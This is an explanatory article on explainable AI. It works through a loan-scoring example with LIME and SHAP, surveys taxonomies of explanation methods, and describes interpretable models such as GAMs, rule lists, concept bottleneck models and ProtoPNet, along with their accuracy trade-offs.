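# Types of AI explanation: ante-hoc, model-specific, example-based, counterfactual, causal, interactive and fairness-focused

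## Basic terms and a loan example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use such models to help decide who gets credit, treatment, bail or an interview. The people affected often cannot tell how a model produced a given output, and neither can the staff who run the models or the regulators who supervise them. This concern predates the term XAI, and statisticians were already fitting linear regressions, whose coefficients are easy to read, in the early nineteenth century. But the field grew suddenly around 2015, as Molnar (2025) recounts in the *Introduction* to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and much of the new work went into methods that can explain any model.

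Those methods now form several families. Some researchers build models simple enough to read. Others leave the model as it is and compute an explanation afterwards, such as a score for each input, a few similar past cases, a changed input that would have led to a different result, or a claim about causes. Some systems let the user ask follow-up questions, and other methods check whether a model treats social groups alike.

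### A model small enough to check by hand

A machine-learning model is a function that takes numbers as input and returns a number or a category. Each input is called a *feature*, and the output is called a *prediction*, even when it isn't about the future. During *training*, a program adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as the program can get them. The weights then normally stay fixed while the model handles new cases.

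Suppose a lender has trained a model on old loans with three features, income, savings and debt, all in thousands of dollars. Training produced this formula:

score = 2 × income + 3 × savings − debt

The lender approves anyone who scores 120 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, savings of 5 and a debt of 15 scores 80 + 15 − 15 = 80, so the lender rejects the application. The average applicant, with an income of 50, savings of 10 and a debt of 10, scores 100 + 30 − 10 = 120, which is exactly enough for approval.

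A person can see how this model works without a special method. Models mostly become opaque as they get larger. A neural network passes its features through many layers of multiplication by trained weights, with nonlinear steps in between, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Molnar notes in the chapter *Methods Overview*. An engineer can print out every one of those numbers and still not understand the prediction. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, has a milder form of the same problem, because each tree is a readable flow chart but nobody can follow a thousand of them together. A lender can also make even the small formula above opaque to applicants by keeping it secret.

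A model that predicts well in testing may still need explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of the posts held back for testing correctly, but only 57.3% of a fresh set of web pages about the same two subjects, not far above chance. Explanations of individual predictions showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The held-back posts came from the same newsgroups and had the same quirks, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

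### Three pairs of terms

The loan model is *intrinsically interpretable*, meaning it is simple enough for a person to understand from its structure. Short decision trees and short lists of if-then rules qualify too. A *post hoc* explanation is computed after a model is trained. Unlike the loan formula, which is its own explanation, a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computes.

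Explanations also differ in scope. A *global* explanation describes the whole model, for example that every extra thousand dollars of savings adds three points. A *local* explanation describes one prediction, for example that this applicant fell short mainly on income. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against inferring one from the other, since a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all in a particular case, or the reverse.

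The remaining pair of terms describes how much access to the model a method needs. A *model-agnostic* method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, runs the model again, and measures how much its error grows. A *model-specific* method needs a certain kind of model or access to its internals, as when a researcher searches for the images that most strongly activate one neuron in a network. A company can replace its model and keep using the same model-agnostic method, but such methods reveal nothing about how the model works internally.

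These pairs cut across one another, and researchers dispute where some methods belong.

### LIME

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. In most of the standard methods the scores are additive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote down the common form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i'$$

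Here $M$ is the number of features, $z_i'$ is 1 when feature $i$ is "present" and 0 when it is "absent", $\phi_i$ is that feature's contribution, and $\phi_0$ is the starting value with every feature absent. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so an absent feature needs a stand-in value, such as its average. The contributions depend a good deal on which stand-in is used.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper, rests on the idea that even a very crooked function often looks roughly straight from close up. The procedure goes like this:

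1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, delete some of the words; for a photo, grey out some patches.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

As a formula, the explanation of input $x$ is the simple model $\hat{g}$ with the smallest total of misfit and complexity:

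$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model, $G$ is the family of simple models on offer, and $\pi_x$ assigns the closeness weights. $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared gap between $f$ and $g$ over all the copies, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features in $g$. The weights fall off with distance, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Somebody has to choose both.

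For the loan model, LIME varies the applicant's three figures slightly and fits a linear function to the resulting scores. If the fit has no penalty, it recovers the weights 2, 3 and −1 exactly, because the loan model is itself linear. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed LIME theoretically for linear functions and found that its coefficients are proportional to the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each feature changes. They also found that LIME can miss features that matter when its parameters are poorly set.

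Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on harder models, starting with ones where they knew the right answer. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one case, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. In their better-known experiment, they trained a classifier on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier called an animal a wolf whenever there was snow, or a light background, at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. That is a large shift, but the researchers had deliberately built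 in the flaw, and a subtler shortcut would be harder to spot.

The paper describes two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", no selection of patches will explain why, since the tone is everywhere. If the model's function bends sharply even close to the input, there may be no line that represents it faithfully. Users can measure how well the line fits the altered copies and report that with the explanation.

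### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), borrows from game theory. Several players earn a payout together; how should they split it? Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, was to imagine the players arriving one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average that over every possible order. In SHAP the features are the players, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and a reference prediction. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

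$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features and $|F|$ is their number. $S$ runs over every subset of the features other than feature $i$, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is its size. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The square bracket is therefore feature $i$'s marginal contribution, which is the change in output when feature $i$ switches from the reference value to the applicant's. The exclamation marks are factorials ($3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$). Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

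With the average applicant as the reference, the loan model has eight subsets to evaluate.

| Figures taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 120 |
| income | 100 |
| savings | 105 |
| debt | 115 |
| income, savings | 85 |
| income, debt | 95 |
| savings, debt | 100 |
| all three | 80 |

Switching income to the applicant's value moves the score from 120 to 100, from 105 to 85, from 115 to 95, or from 100 to 80, depending on what has already been switched. The fractions for these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Each change is −20, so the average is also −20. The same calculation gives −15 for savings and −5 for debt. The three values add up to −40, which is the full difference between the scores of 120 and 80.

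Lundberg and Lee state that, for a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from its average. That gives 2 × (40 − 50) = −20, 3 × (5 − 10) = −15 and −1 × (15 − 10) = −5. LIME ranked savings first because they have the largest weight per dollar, but income has the largest Shapley value in magnitude because the applicant's income is further below average than their savings. LIME's coefficients would also be the same for every applicant to this lender, whereas the Shapley values are specific to this applicant.

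Averaging over orders did not affect the result of that calculation, but it does if we explain the lender's decision (1 for approval, 0 for denial) instead of the score. The average applicant only just passes, so replacing any one of the three average figures with this applicant's figure leads to denial. Whichever feature is switched first gets the full −1, and the other two get 0. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of −1/3. Income no longer stands out, even though the model and the applicant are the same as before.

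Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values with a uniqueness proof. They require local accuracy (the contributions and the starting value sum to the prediction), missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency (if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall). Among additive explanations, only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME with its usual weights does not, but Lundberg and Lee derived different weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values exactly, a method they called Kernel SHAP.

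The proof leaves the reference open, and changing the reference can completely change the attributions. If the average applicant is replaced with one who has an income of 40, savings of 20 and a debt of 20, and who also scores 120, the Shapley values become 0 for income, −45 for savings and +5 for debt. They still add up to −40. Both sets of values are correct because each is relative to a different reference applicant. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions like this choice of reference, and that anyone who publishes attributions should state them.

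Most applications use a whole dataset as the reference, which creates another problem when features are correlated. Filling in the absent features from randomly drawn cases can produce unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and enormous savings. Drawing only from cases that resemble the applicant on the features already present avoids this, but it confuses a feature's effect in the model with the effects of other features correlated with it in the data. Sarpong and Commey cite researchers who support each approach.

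Exact calculation takes much more computation as features are added, because three features make 8 subsets but 20 make more than a million. Sarpong and Commey regard it as generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the subsets. TreeSHAP, a model-specific variant, uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

An applicant who receives the list "income −20, savings −15, debt −5" still does not know what to change. The −20 compares this income with the average one, and Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* warns against using such a number to predict the effect of a raise. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar application that would have passed, comes closer to what the applicant needs. The list also does not show which past borrowers led the training program to weight savings so heavily. If people save out of what they earn,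 part of the −15 for savings may be the result of a low income, but the calculation treats the two as unrelated. The applicant also cannot tell from the list whether the lender's model treats other groups in the same way. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get their loans, but the explanations show the model penalising one more heavily for debt and rewarding the other more generously for income, a difference that cannot be seen in a single applicant's scores.

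## How the literature sorts explanation methods

Surveys of explanation methods often put LIME and SHAP in different categories, even though both give each feature a score. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that use or propose a taxonomy, a scheme for sorting methods into categories. Speith picked the papers as representative and did not search systematically, but they include some of the field's most widely read surveys.

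### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Most of the eleven papers distinguish ante-hoc from post hoc methods, model-specific from model-agnostic ones, and local from global ones. *Ante-hoc* is the usual opposite of post hoc, though authors disagree about its exact meaning. The papers otherwise sort methods by different criteria, and Speith groups the papers into four approaches.

The *functioning-based* approach sorts methods by how they get information out of a model. For example, the categories in Samek and Müller (2019) include methods that make small changes to the input, methods that use the model's structure, such as its gradients, and "meta-explanations", which pool the results of other explanation methods. Speith recommends this approach to people who develop new methods.

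Someone choosing a method for an application usually cares more about its output than about how it works. The *result-based* approach, which McDermid and colleagues (2021) follow, sorts methods by that output, with categories for feature importance, examples and surrogate models. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original one, like LIME's linear fit. How a method works does not determine the kind of result it produces. Methods that alter the input can produce feature scores or a surrogate, and methods that use the model's structure can also produce a surrogate.

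Five of the papers take a *conceptual* approach. They describe each method along several separate dimensions, and more can be added as needed. Sokol and Flach proposed more than 30 dimensions, with a "cohort" level between local and global. A list that long describes a single method thoroughly, but it no longer works as an overview of the field.

The remaining four papers are *mixed*. They split methods by stage and by access to the model, then place four categories side by side at the bottom: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith thinks these papers suit newcomers because they cover so many methods, but warns that the bottom row is misleading because a reader will assume that each method belongs in only one category. LIME could go in all four because it fits a simplified model, scores features, can show the result as highlighted patches of a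 photo, and explains one prediction.

### One method in several boxes

The disagreements are clearest in Speith's comparison of the categories that different papers give to the same methods. Angelov and colleagues (2021) and Belle and Papantonis (2021) both take the mixed approach. A dash means that the paper does not classify the method.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
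|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | – | local explanation | example-based | – |
| LIME | surrogate model | simplification | feature importance, by perturbation | surrogate |
| SHAP | feature-oriented | feature relevance | feature importance, by perturbation | – |
| DeepLIFT | – | feature relevance | feature importance, by perturbation | uses the model's structure |
| Integrated Gradients | – | feature relevance | feature importance, by gradients | local perturbation |

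Some of these differences are only in wording. "Simplification" and "surrogate" name the same category, although a newcomer could easily think "simplification" means that somebody has simplified the model itself. The two labels for counterfactual explanations are compatible, because "local" describes the explanation's scope and "example-based" describes its form.

Classifications of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which both compute feature attributions for neural networks, are harder to reconcile. McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT works by perturbing the input and Integrated Gradients doesn't, while Samek and Müller say the reverse. Each method partly fits both descriptions, so assigning it to only one category is arbitrary. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients, but it takes them at a series of altered inputs between a reference input and the real one. DeepLIFT compares the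 network's activity on the real input with its activity on a reference input, and passes the differences back through the layers.

Speith proposes keeping the conceptual approach and adding two dimensions, functioning and result, to stage, access, scope and output format. The dimensions are mostly independent, and a method can have several values on a single dimension. For example, LIME's result is both a surrogate model and a set of feature scores. Speith also proposes a searchable database of methods classified this way, and a decision tree of questions to help people choose a method.

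The proposal leaves some difficulties unresolved. Speith puts counterfactual explanations in yet another category, feature relevance, because they show which inputs would have to change to alter the output. But they don't give features a score. The same category includes TCAV, a method that measures how much a user-defined concept, such as stripes, matters to a classification. Speith concedes that the category would need subdividing to separate such different results.

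### What later and larger schemes add

*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) is one of Speith's eleven papers and the source of the output-format dimension. Vilone and Longo reviewed more than 200 articles and sorted explanations into numbers, rules, text, visuals and mixtures of these. They argue that the right format depends on the audience, since numbers are compact but many people find them dull and hard to understand. The kind of model doesn't determine the format. Feature Tweaking, for instance, explains random forests, which consist of rules, but it returns the size of the shift needed to move an input into another class. Vilone and Longo therefore list it under numerical explanations, though most researchers would call it a counterfactual method.

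*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to merge the competing schemes. Schwalbe and Finzel analysed more than 70 surveys and arranged their terms to follow the steps of building an explanation system. The builder defines the task and checks how interpretable the model already is, then chooses an explainer by its inputs, outputs, interactivity and formal constraints, and finally picks metrics to evaluate it. Treating interactivity as a separate property was useful because earlier schemes had mostly described explanations as finished products. Schwalbe and Finzel count a system as interactive if the user can explore an explanation step by step or correct the model.

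Two schemes from August 2025 start from the user instead of the algorithm. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match methods to developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and the people affected by a decision. They recommend counterfactuals for every group except developers, and tracing circuits inside a network only for developers. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the literature explains only a model's outputs. Their taxonomy also covers the data, the analysis set-up, the learning process, the model's quality and the communication channel, and it includes 112 questions that users might ask.

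Other recent taxonomies are narrower. Sarpong and Commey classify only feature attribution methods and match each one to the mathematical axioms it satisfies. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 studies of models that analyze tissue images. It classifies each method by stage, access and scope, and also assigns it to one of five families (backpropagation-based, perturbation-based, feature-based, concept-based and example-based).

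The newest framework classifies the steps of a method rather than the whole method. In *GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations), Zhong (2026) gives each step one of five roles: interpreting the data, reading the model, recording its outputs, running extra analysis, or selecting and wording what the recipient will see. One of Zhong's examples is EECE, a method that finds counterfactuals for random forests. Reading the leaves of the trees counts as reading the model, searching them for candidates counts as extra analysis, and running the forest on each candidate counts as recording outputs. The framework also records the source, assumptions and limitations of each claim in the explanation.

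Zhong's scheme distinguishes explanations that ordinary labels group together. Suppose two lenders each show an applicant the same if-then rule. One lender's model is a list of such rules, so the applicant sees the rule that decided the case. The other lender uses a neural network and took the rule from a surrogate tree, which only approximates the network. Both explanations are "rule-based", but the scheme assigns the rules different roles. It also handles methods that combine two families and so can have several correct labels. It is unknown whether other people would assign the roles the same way. Zhong compared the scheme with earlier frameworks using one person's coding of three hand-picked methods, and recommends a test with at least two independent coders and unfamiliar methods.

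Researchers now agree more about the dimensions than they did in 2022. Popoola and Sheppard sort methods by scope, model dependence, explanation type and timing, citing Speith as well as Schwalbe and Finzel for these dimensions. Innani and colleagues build on the three distinctions Speith found in the older papers, and Zhong treats those distinctions as standard.

Papers seem to agree much less on how to group methods into families. Dhar and colleagues call SHAP a surrogate method and counterfactuals example-based. Innani and colleagues call LIME perturbation-based and SHAP feature-based, even though Kernel SHAP, like LIME, fits a regression using altered inputs. They also say that, for convenience, they discuss attention weights, which a network computes while making its prediction, alongside methods that trace a finished prediction backwards.

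### What "ante-hoc" means

Authors use "post hoc" fairly consistently, but they use "ante-hoc" in several senses. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) found the term applied to transparent models, to systems where the explanation and the prediction come from the same model, and to models that are themselves the explanation. It can also mean a model whose form respects the constraints of its domain, whether or not a layperson could understand it.

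The main dispute is whether ante-hoc means the same as intrinsically interpretable. Schwalbe and Finzel treat the two as synonyms, as does *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), which adds that such models are not always as simple as a decision tree or a linear formula. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish them. Their example of an ante-hoc method is the concept bottleneck model, a neural network that first predicts concepts people have names for, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to predict the category. Its designers had to build the explanation in, whereas a linear model is readable without that effort.

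Some authors use "intrinsic" more broadly. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) applies it to any method that generates an explanation while making a prediction and relies on that explanation. This definition includes concept bottleneck models, even though the network that detects the concepts remains opaque.

The simplest solution is to use "ante-hoc" as the broader term, for every model whose designers provided for explanation before or during training. Intrinsically interpretable models, such as the loan formula, are then the simplest kind of ante-hoc model. A concept bottleneck model is also ante-hoc, but it is not intrinsically interpretable.

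Even then, the border with post hoc explanation is blurred. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a decision tree too large for anyone to read. After training, a program can extract one short rule from the tree or construct a counterfactual from two neighbouring leaves. The explanation is literally post hoc, but it is also faithful because the program reads the tree itself rather than an imitation of it. Sokol and Vogt consider the source of an explanation's information more important than when it is extracted.

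### Six names for six questions

Much of the confusion over families goes away once their names stop looking like rival categories. Each belongs to a different question.

| Family name | Question | Some other possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ante-hoc | When does the explanation originate? | after training (post hoc) |
| Model-specific | What access does the method need? | inputs and outputs only (model-agnostic) |
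| Example-based | What form does the explanation take? | feature scores, rules, text |
| Causal | What does it claim? | a correlation, a resemblance, a share of a score |
| Interactive | How does it reach the user? | as one fixed report |
| Fairness-focused | What is it for? | debugging, recourse, scientific discovery |

Three methods show how the labels combine. The first is Kernel SHAP, applied to the rejected loan applicant. The second is EECE, supposing the lender had used a random forest. The third is ProtoPNet, an image classifier that bases its prediction on how closely parts of a picture resemble typical parts it learned from training images.

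| Question | Kernel SHAP | EECE | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | post hoc | post hoc | **ante-hoc** |
| Access | model-agnostic | **model-specific** | **model-specific** |
| Form | feature scores | changed version of the input, which some authors call **example-based** | **example-based** |
| Claim | each feature's share of the gap from a reference | this change would alter the forest's output | these parts resemble those prototypes |
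| Delivery | fixed list | fixed set of candidates | fixed display |
| Purpose | open | usually recourse | open |

ProtoPNet belongs to three of the six families, and Kernel SHAP belongs to none. The questions of stage and access are also not completely independent. Innani and colleagues describe them as separate axes, but Vilone and Longo seem right that an ante-hoc method is always model-specific, because its explanation is part of one particular model.

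None of the three methods is causal in the sense of identifying causes in the world. EECE comes closest. It runs the forest on every candidate, so it can establish that a higher income would change the forest's output, but not that a raise would make a borrower more likely to repay. Zhong likewise warns that people may not be able to act on a change that alters a model's score. Innani and colleagues draw a related distinction between *causal validity*, meaning that altering the highlighted part of an image changes the prediction, and *causability*, meaning that the explanation helps an expert reach a sound causal understanding. If a cancer model's prediction depends on the edge of a slide, a heatmap of that edge can have causal validity without helping a pathologist understand the tumour.

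An explanation's purpose and delivery can change while the algorithm stays the same. If the lender compares Kernel SHAP scores between men and women, the scores become part of a fairness-focused explanation. If an applicant can reply that her debt is fixed until next year and request another candidate from EECE, the explanation becomes interactive.

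## Models built to explain themselves (ante-hoc)

The loan formula is easy to read but rigid, because an extra thousand dollars of savings adds three points whether the applicant has nothing in the bank or a million. Researchers have tried to build models that fit data better but are still readable. Some loosen the formula a little, while others start from a neural network and force its predictions through a stage that a person can inspect.

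### Additive models

A *generalized additive model* (GAM), which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, replaces each weight in a linear formula with a curve:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_M(x_M)$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $f_j$ is the curve for that feature, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. The function $g$ puts the expected outcome $\mathbb{E}[y]$ on a scale where the features' contributions can sensibly be added, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The explanation is a set of plots, one per feature. To explain one prediction, you look up the height of each curve at the applicant's value and add the heights. In the loan model, the savings curve is the straight line 3 × savings. A GAM could instead learn that extra savings help a lot up to 20 and hardly at all after that.

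An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) builds the curves out of very small decision trees. The training program fits a tree to the remaining error using only the first feature, adds a small fraction of that tree to the feature's curve, and then does the same for the next feature. After thousands of rounds, it has summed each feature's trees into one curve. Training minimizes the usual prediction loss, and the model is readable only because each tree is limited to one feature. EBMs can also include a few two-feature terms, which users see as heatmaps.

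*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) makes the best-known case for these plots. Its model of pneumonia deaths contained a term that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, since hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively and more of them survived, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger. Doctors could see the term and remove it, whereas a neural network trained on the same records might well have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

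Correlated features make the plots much less trustworthy. Suppose every past borrower had savings of exactly one fifth of their income. Then three formulas give all of them identical scores:

- 2 × income + 3 × savings − debt
- 2.6 × income − debt
- 13 × savings − debt

The training data cannot show which of the three models is right, yet the second has a flat savings curve and the third a flat income curve. The models also give new applicants different scores. An applicant with an income of 40, savings of 20 and a debt of 20 scores 120 under the first model, 84 under the second and 240 under the third. Real correlations are seldom perfect, but when two features are strongly correlated, the data still poorly determine how to divide their effect between the two curves. Developers can drop one of the features. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems and colleagues (2023) instead add a penalty to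 the training loss when the outputs of different curves are correlated. The penalty makes the plots easier to interpret, but it can't reveal which feature matters for repayment.

### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list is a chain of "if … else if … else" statements. Older algorithms built such lists greedily, one good-looking rule at a time, and could end up with a poor list. CORELS, which Elaine Angelino and colleagues published in 2018, searches for the list $d$ with the smallest value of

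$$R(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d(x_i) \neq y_i] + \lambda K$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list misclassifies, and $K$ is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point.

There are too many possible lists to try them all. But the first rules in a list decide the cases they cover, and later rules can't correct their mistakes. If those mistakes plus the penalty for the rules already exceed the total for the best list found so far, the program can discard every list that begins with those rules. Once it has searched or discarded every list, the best one it found is provably optimal for that $\lambda$ and that set of candidate rules. Related algorithms do the same for decision trees, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per leaf.

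CORELS produced a short list of rules from Florida criminal records. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use.

### Concept bottleneck models

Curves and rules only help if each feature means something by itself, which a single x-ray pixel doesn't. Concept bottleneck models address this by predicting named concepts first and then predicting the label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea with modern neural networks. Its knee model estimates ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and grades arthritis from those estimates.

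Training requires examples with both concept labels $c$ and a final label $y$. If $g$ is the network from input to concepts and $f$ is the model from concepts to label, *joint* training minimises

$$\sum_i \Bigl[\, L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\bigr) \Bigr]$$

$L_Y$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to concept errors. In *sequential* training, developers first fit $g$ to the concepts, then fit $f$ to the outputs of $g$. In *independent* training, $f$ learns from the true concepts and receives $g$'s estimates only once the model is in use.

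Suppose our lender stops asking for income, savings and debt, and has a network estimate them from scanned bank statements. The old formula stays as the second stage. One applicant really has an income of 50, savings of 10 and debt of 10, but the network misses an account and estimates her savings at 4. Her score is 100 + 12 − 10 = 102, so the lender rejects her. A clerk can check the three estimates against the statements and replace the 4 with a 10, without needing to understand the network. Her score becomes 100 + 30 − 10 = 120, and she gets the loan.

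Koh and colleagues simulated this kind of correction by replacing estimates with the true values in their dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Corrections also helped on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, although the researchers assumed there that experts never misjudge a wing colour. One knee model, whose $\lambda$ was so low that its "concepts" no longer matched their names, got slightly worse with correction.

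The second stage isn't always readable either. In the knee model, it was a small neural network. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) replace the second stage with a compact tree-based model that imitates it, and use the trees to pick which concepts a person should check first.

### Prototype networks

Concept labels are expensive, and ProtoPNet does without them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built it from an ordinary image network that converts a photo into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each described by at least 128 numbers. Each bird species has ten *prototypes*, which are lists of numbers of the same length. A prototype $p$ receives a score from the patch $z$ closest to it:

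$$s(p) = \max_{z}\, \log \frac{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the patch and the prototype match exactly. A final layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. For one photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a prototypical head of that species, and the wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing.

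Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together to minimise

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

CrsEnt is the ordinary classification loss. Clst is the average squared distance between a training photo's best-matching patch and the nearest prototype of its own species, so minimising it pulls the two together. Sep is the negative of the same measure for prototypes of other species, so minimising it pushes the patch and those prototypes apart. In the second stage, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest real training patch from its species, so every prototype can be shown as part of a photo. The third stage adjusts the final weights and shrinks those that link a prototype to other species, so that few predictions depend on what a bird does not resemble. ProtoPNet uses its prototypes to make predictions, whereas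 other methods pick typical examples from the data after training.

### What readability costs in accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, argued that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful features when the data is carefully prepared. Many different models tend to fit the same data almost equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Rudin was disputing a claim found in many introductions to the field, that accuracy falls as interpretability rises.

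Rudin also argued that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box. If it agreed with the black box everywhere, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant has no way of knowing whether their case is one of those. Rudin concluded that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs about as well.

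One reply is that good evidence of performance matters more than an explanation of either kind. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that classed performance and generalizability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability only as recommended. On this view, a clinical trial can justify a tool without an explanation of each prediction. This reply is compatible with Rudin's conclusion when an equally good readable model is available, and is stronger when there is no such model. Another reply, which Rudin partly concedes, is that building a good interpretable model takes more expertise and labour than training a black box.

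Recent evidence on tabular data supports her view. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven widely used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

Images are harder, and the results depend on the design and the underlying network. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) tests ProtoPNets on photos as part of a system that can also use genetic data. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each image without any labels, using at most 16 part concepts from a learned set of 1,024. For *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts, so the researchers knew the true rule and every true concept.

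| Task and design | With built-in explanation | Standard model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays, concept bottleneck (error, lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.441 | Koh and colleagues |
| CUB birds, concept bottleneck | 80.1% | 82.5% | Koh and colleagues |
| CUB birds, ProtoPNet on VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| CUB birds, ProtoPNet on ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | Chen and colleagues |
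| Photos, ProtoPNet on ResNet-50 | 79.1% | 78.3% | *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* |
| Photos, ProtoPNet on DenseNet-161 | 80.5% | 84.0% | *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* |
| ImageNet, part concepts | 83.2% | 83.4% | Pardyl and colleagues |
| Robots, concept bottleneck | 84.5% | 88% | Skirzyński and colleagues |
| Robots, after correcting every concept | 92.0% | 88% | Skirzyński and colleagues |

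These models lose at most a few points of accuracy in these tests, and sometimes none. The ImageNet result is the most impressive because the task is so broad, but DisParQ uses a small transformer to combine the concepts before classification, so it is harder to see how they lead to the label than with ProtoPNet's weighted sum.

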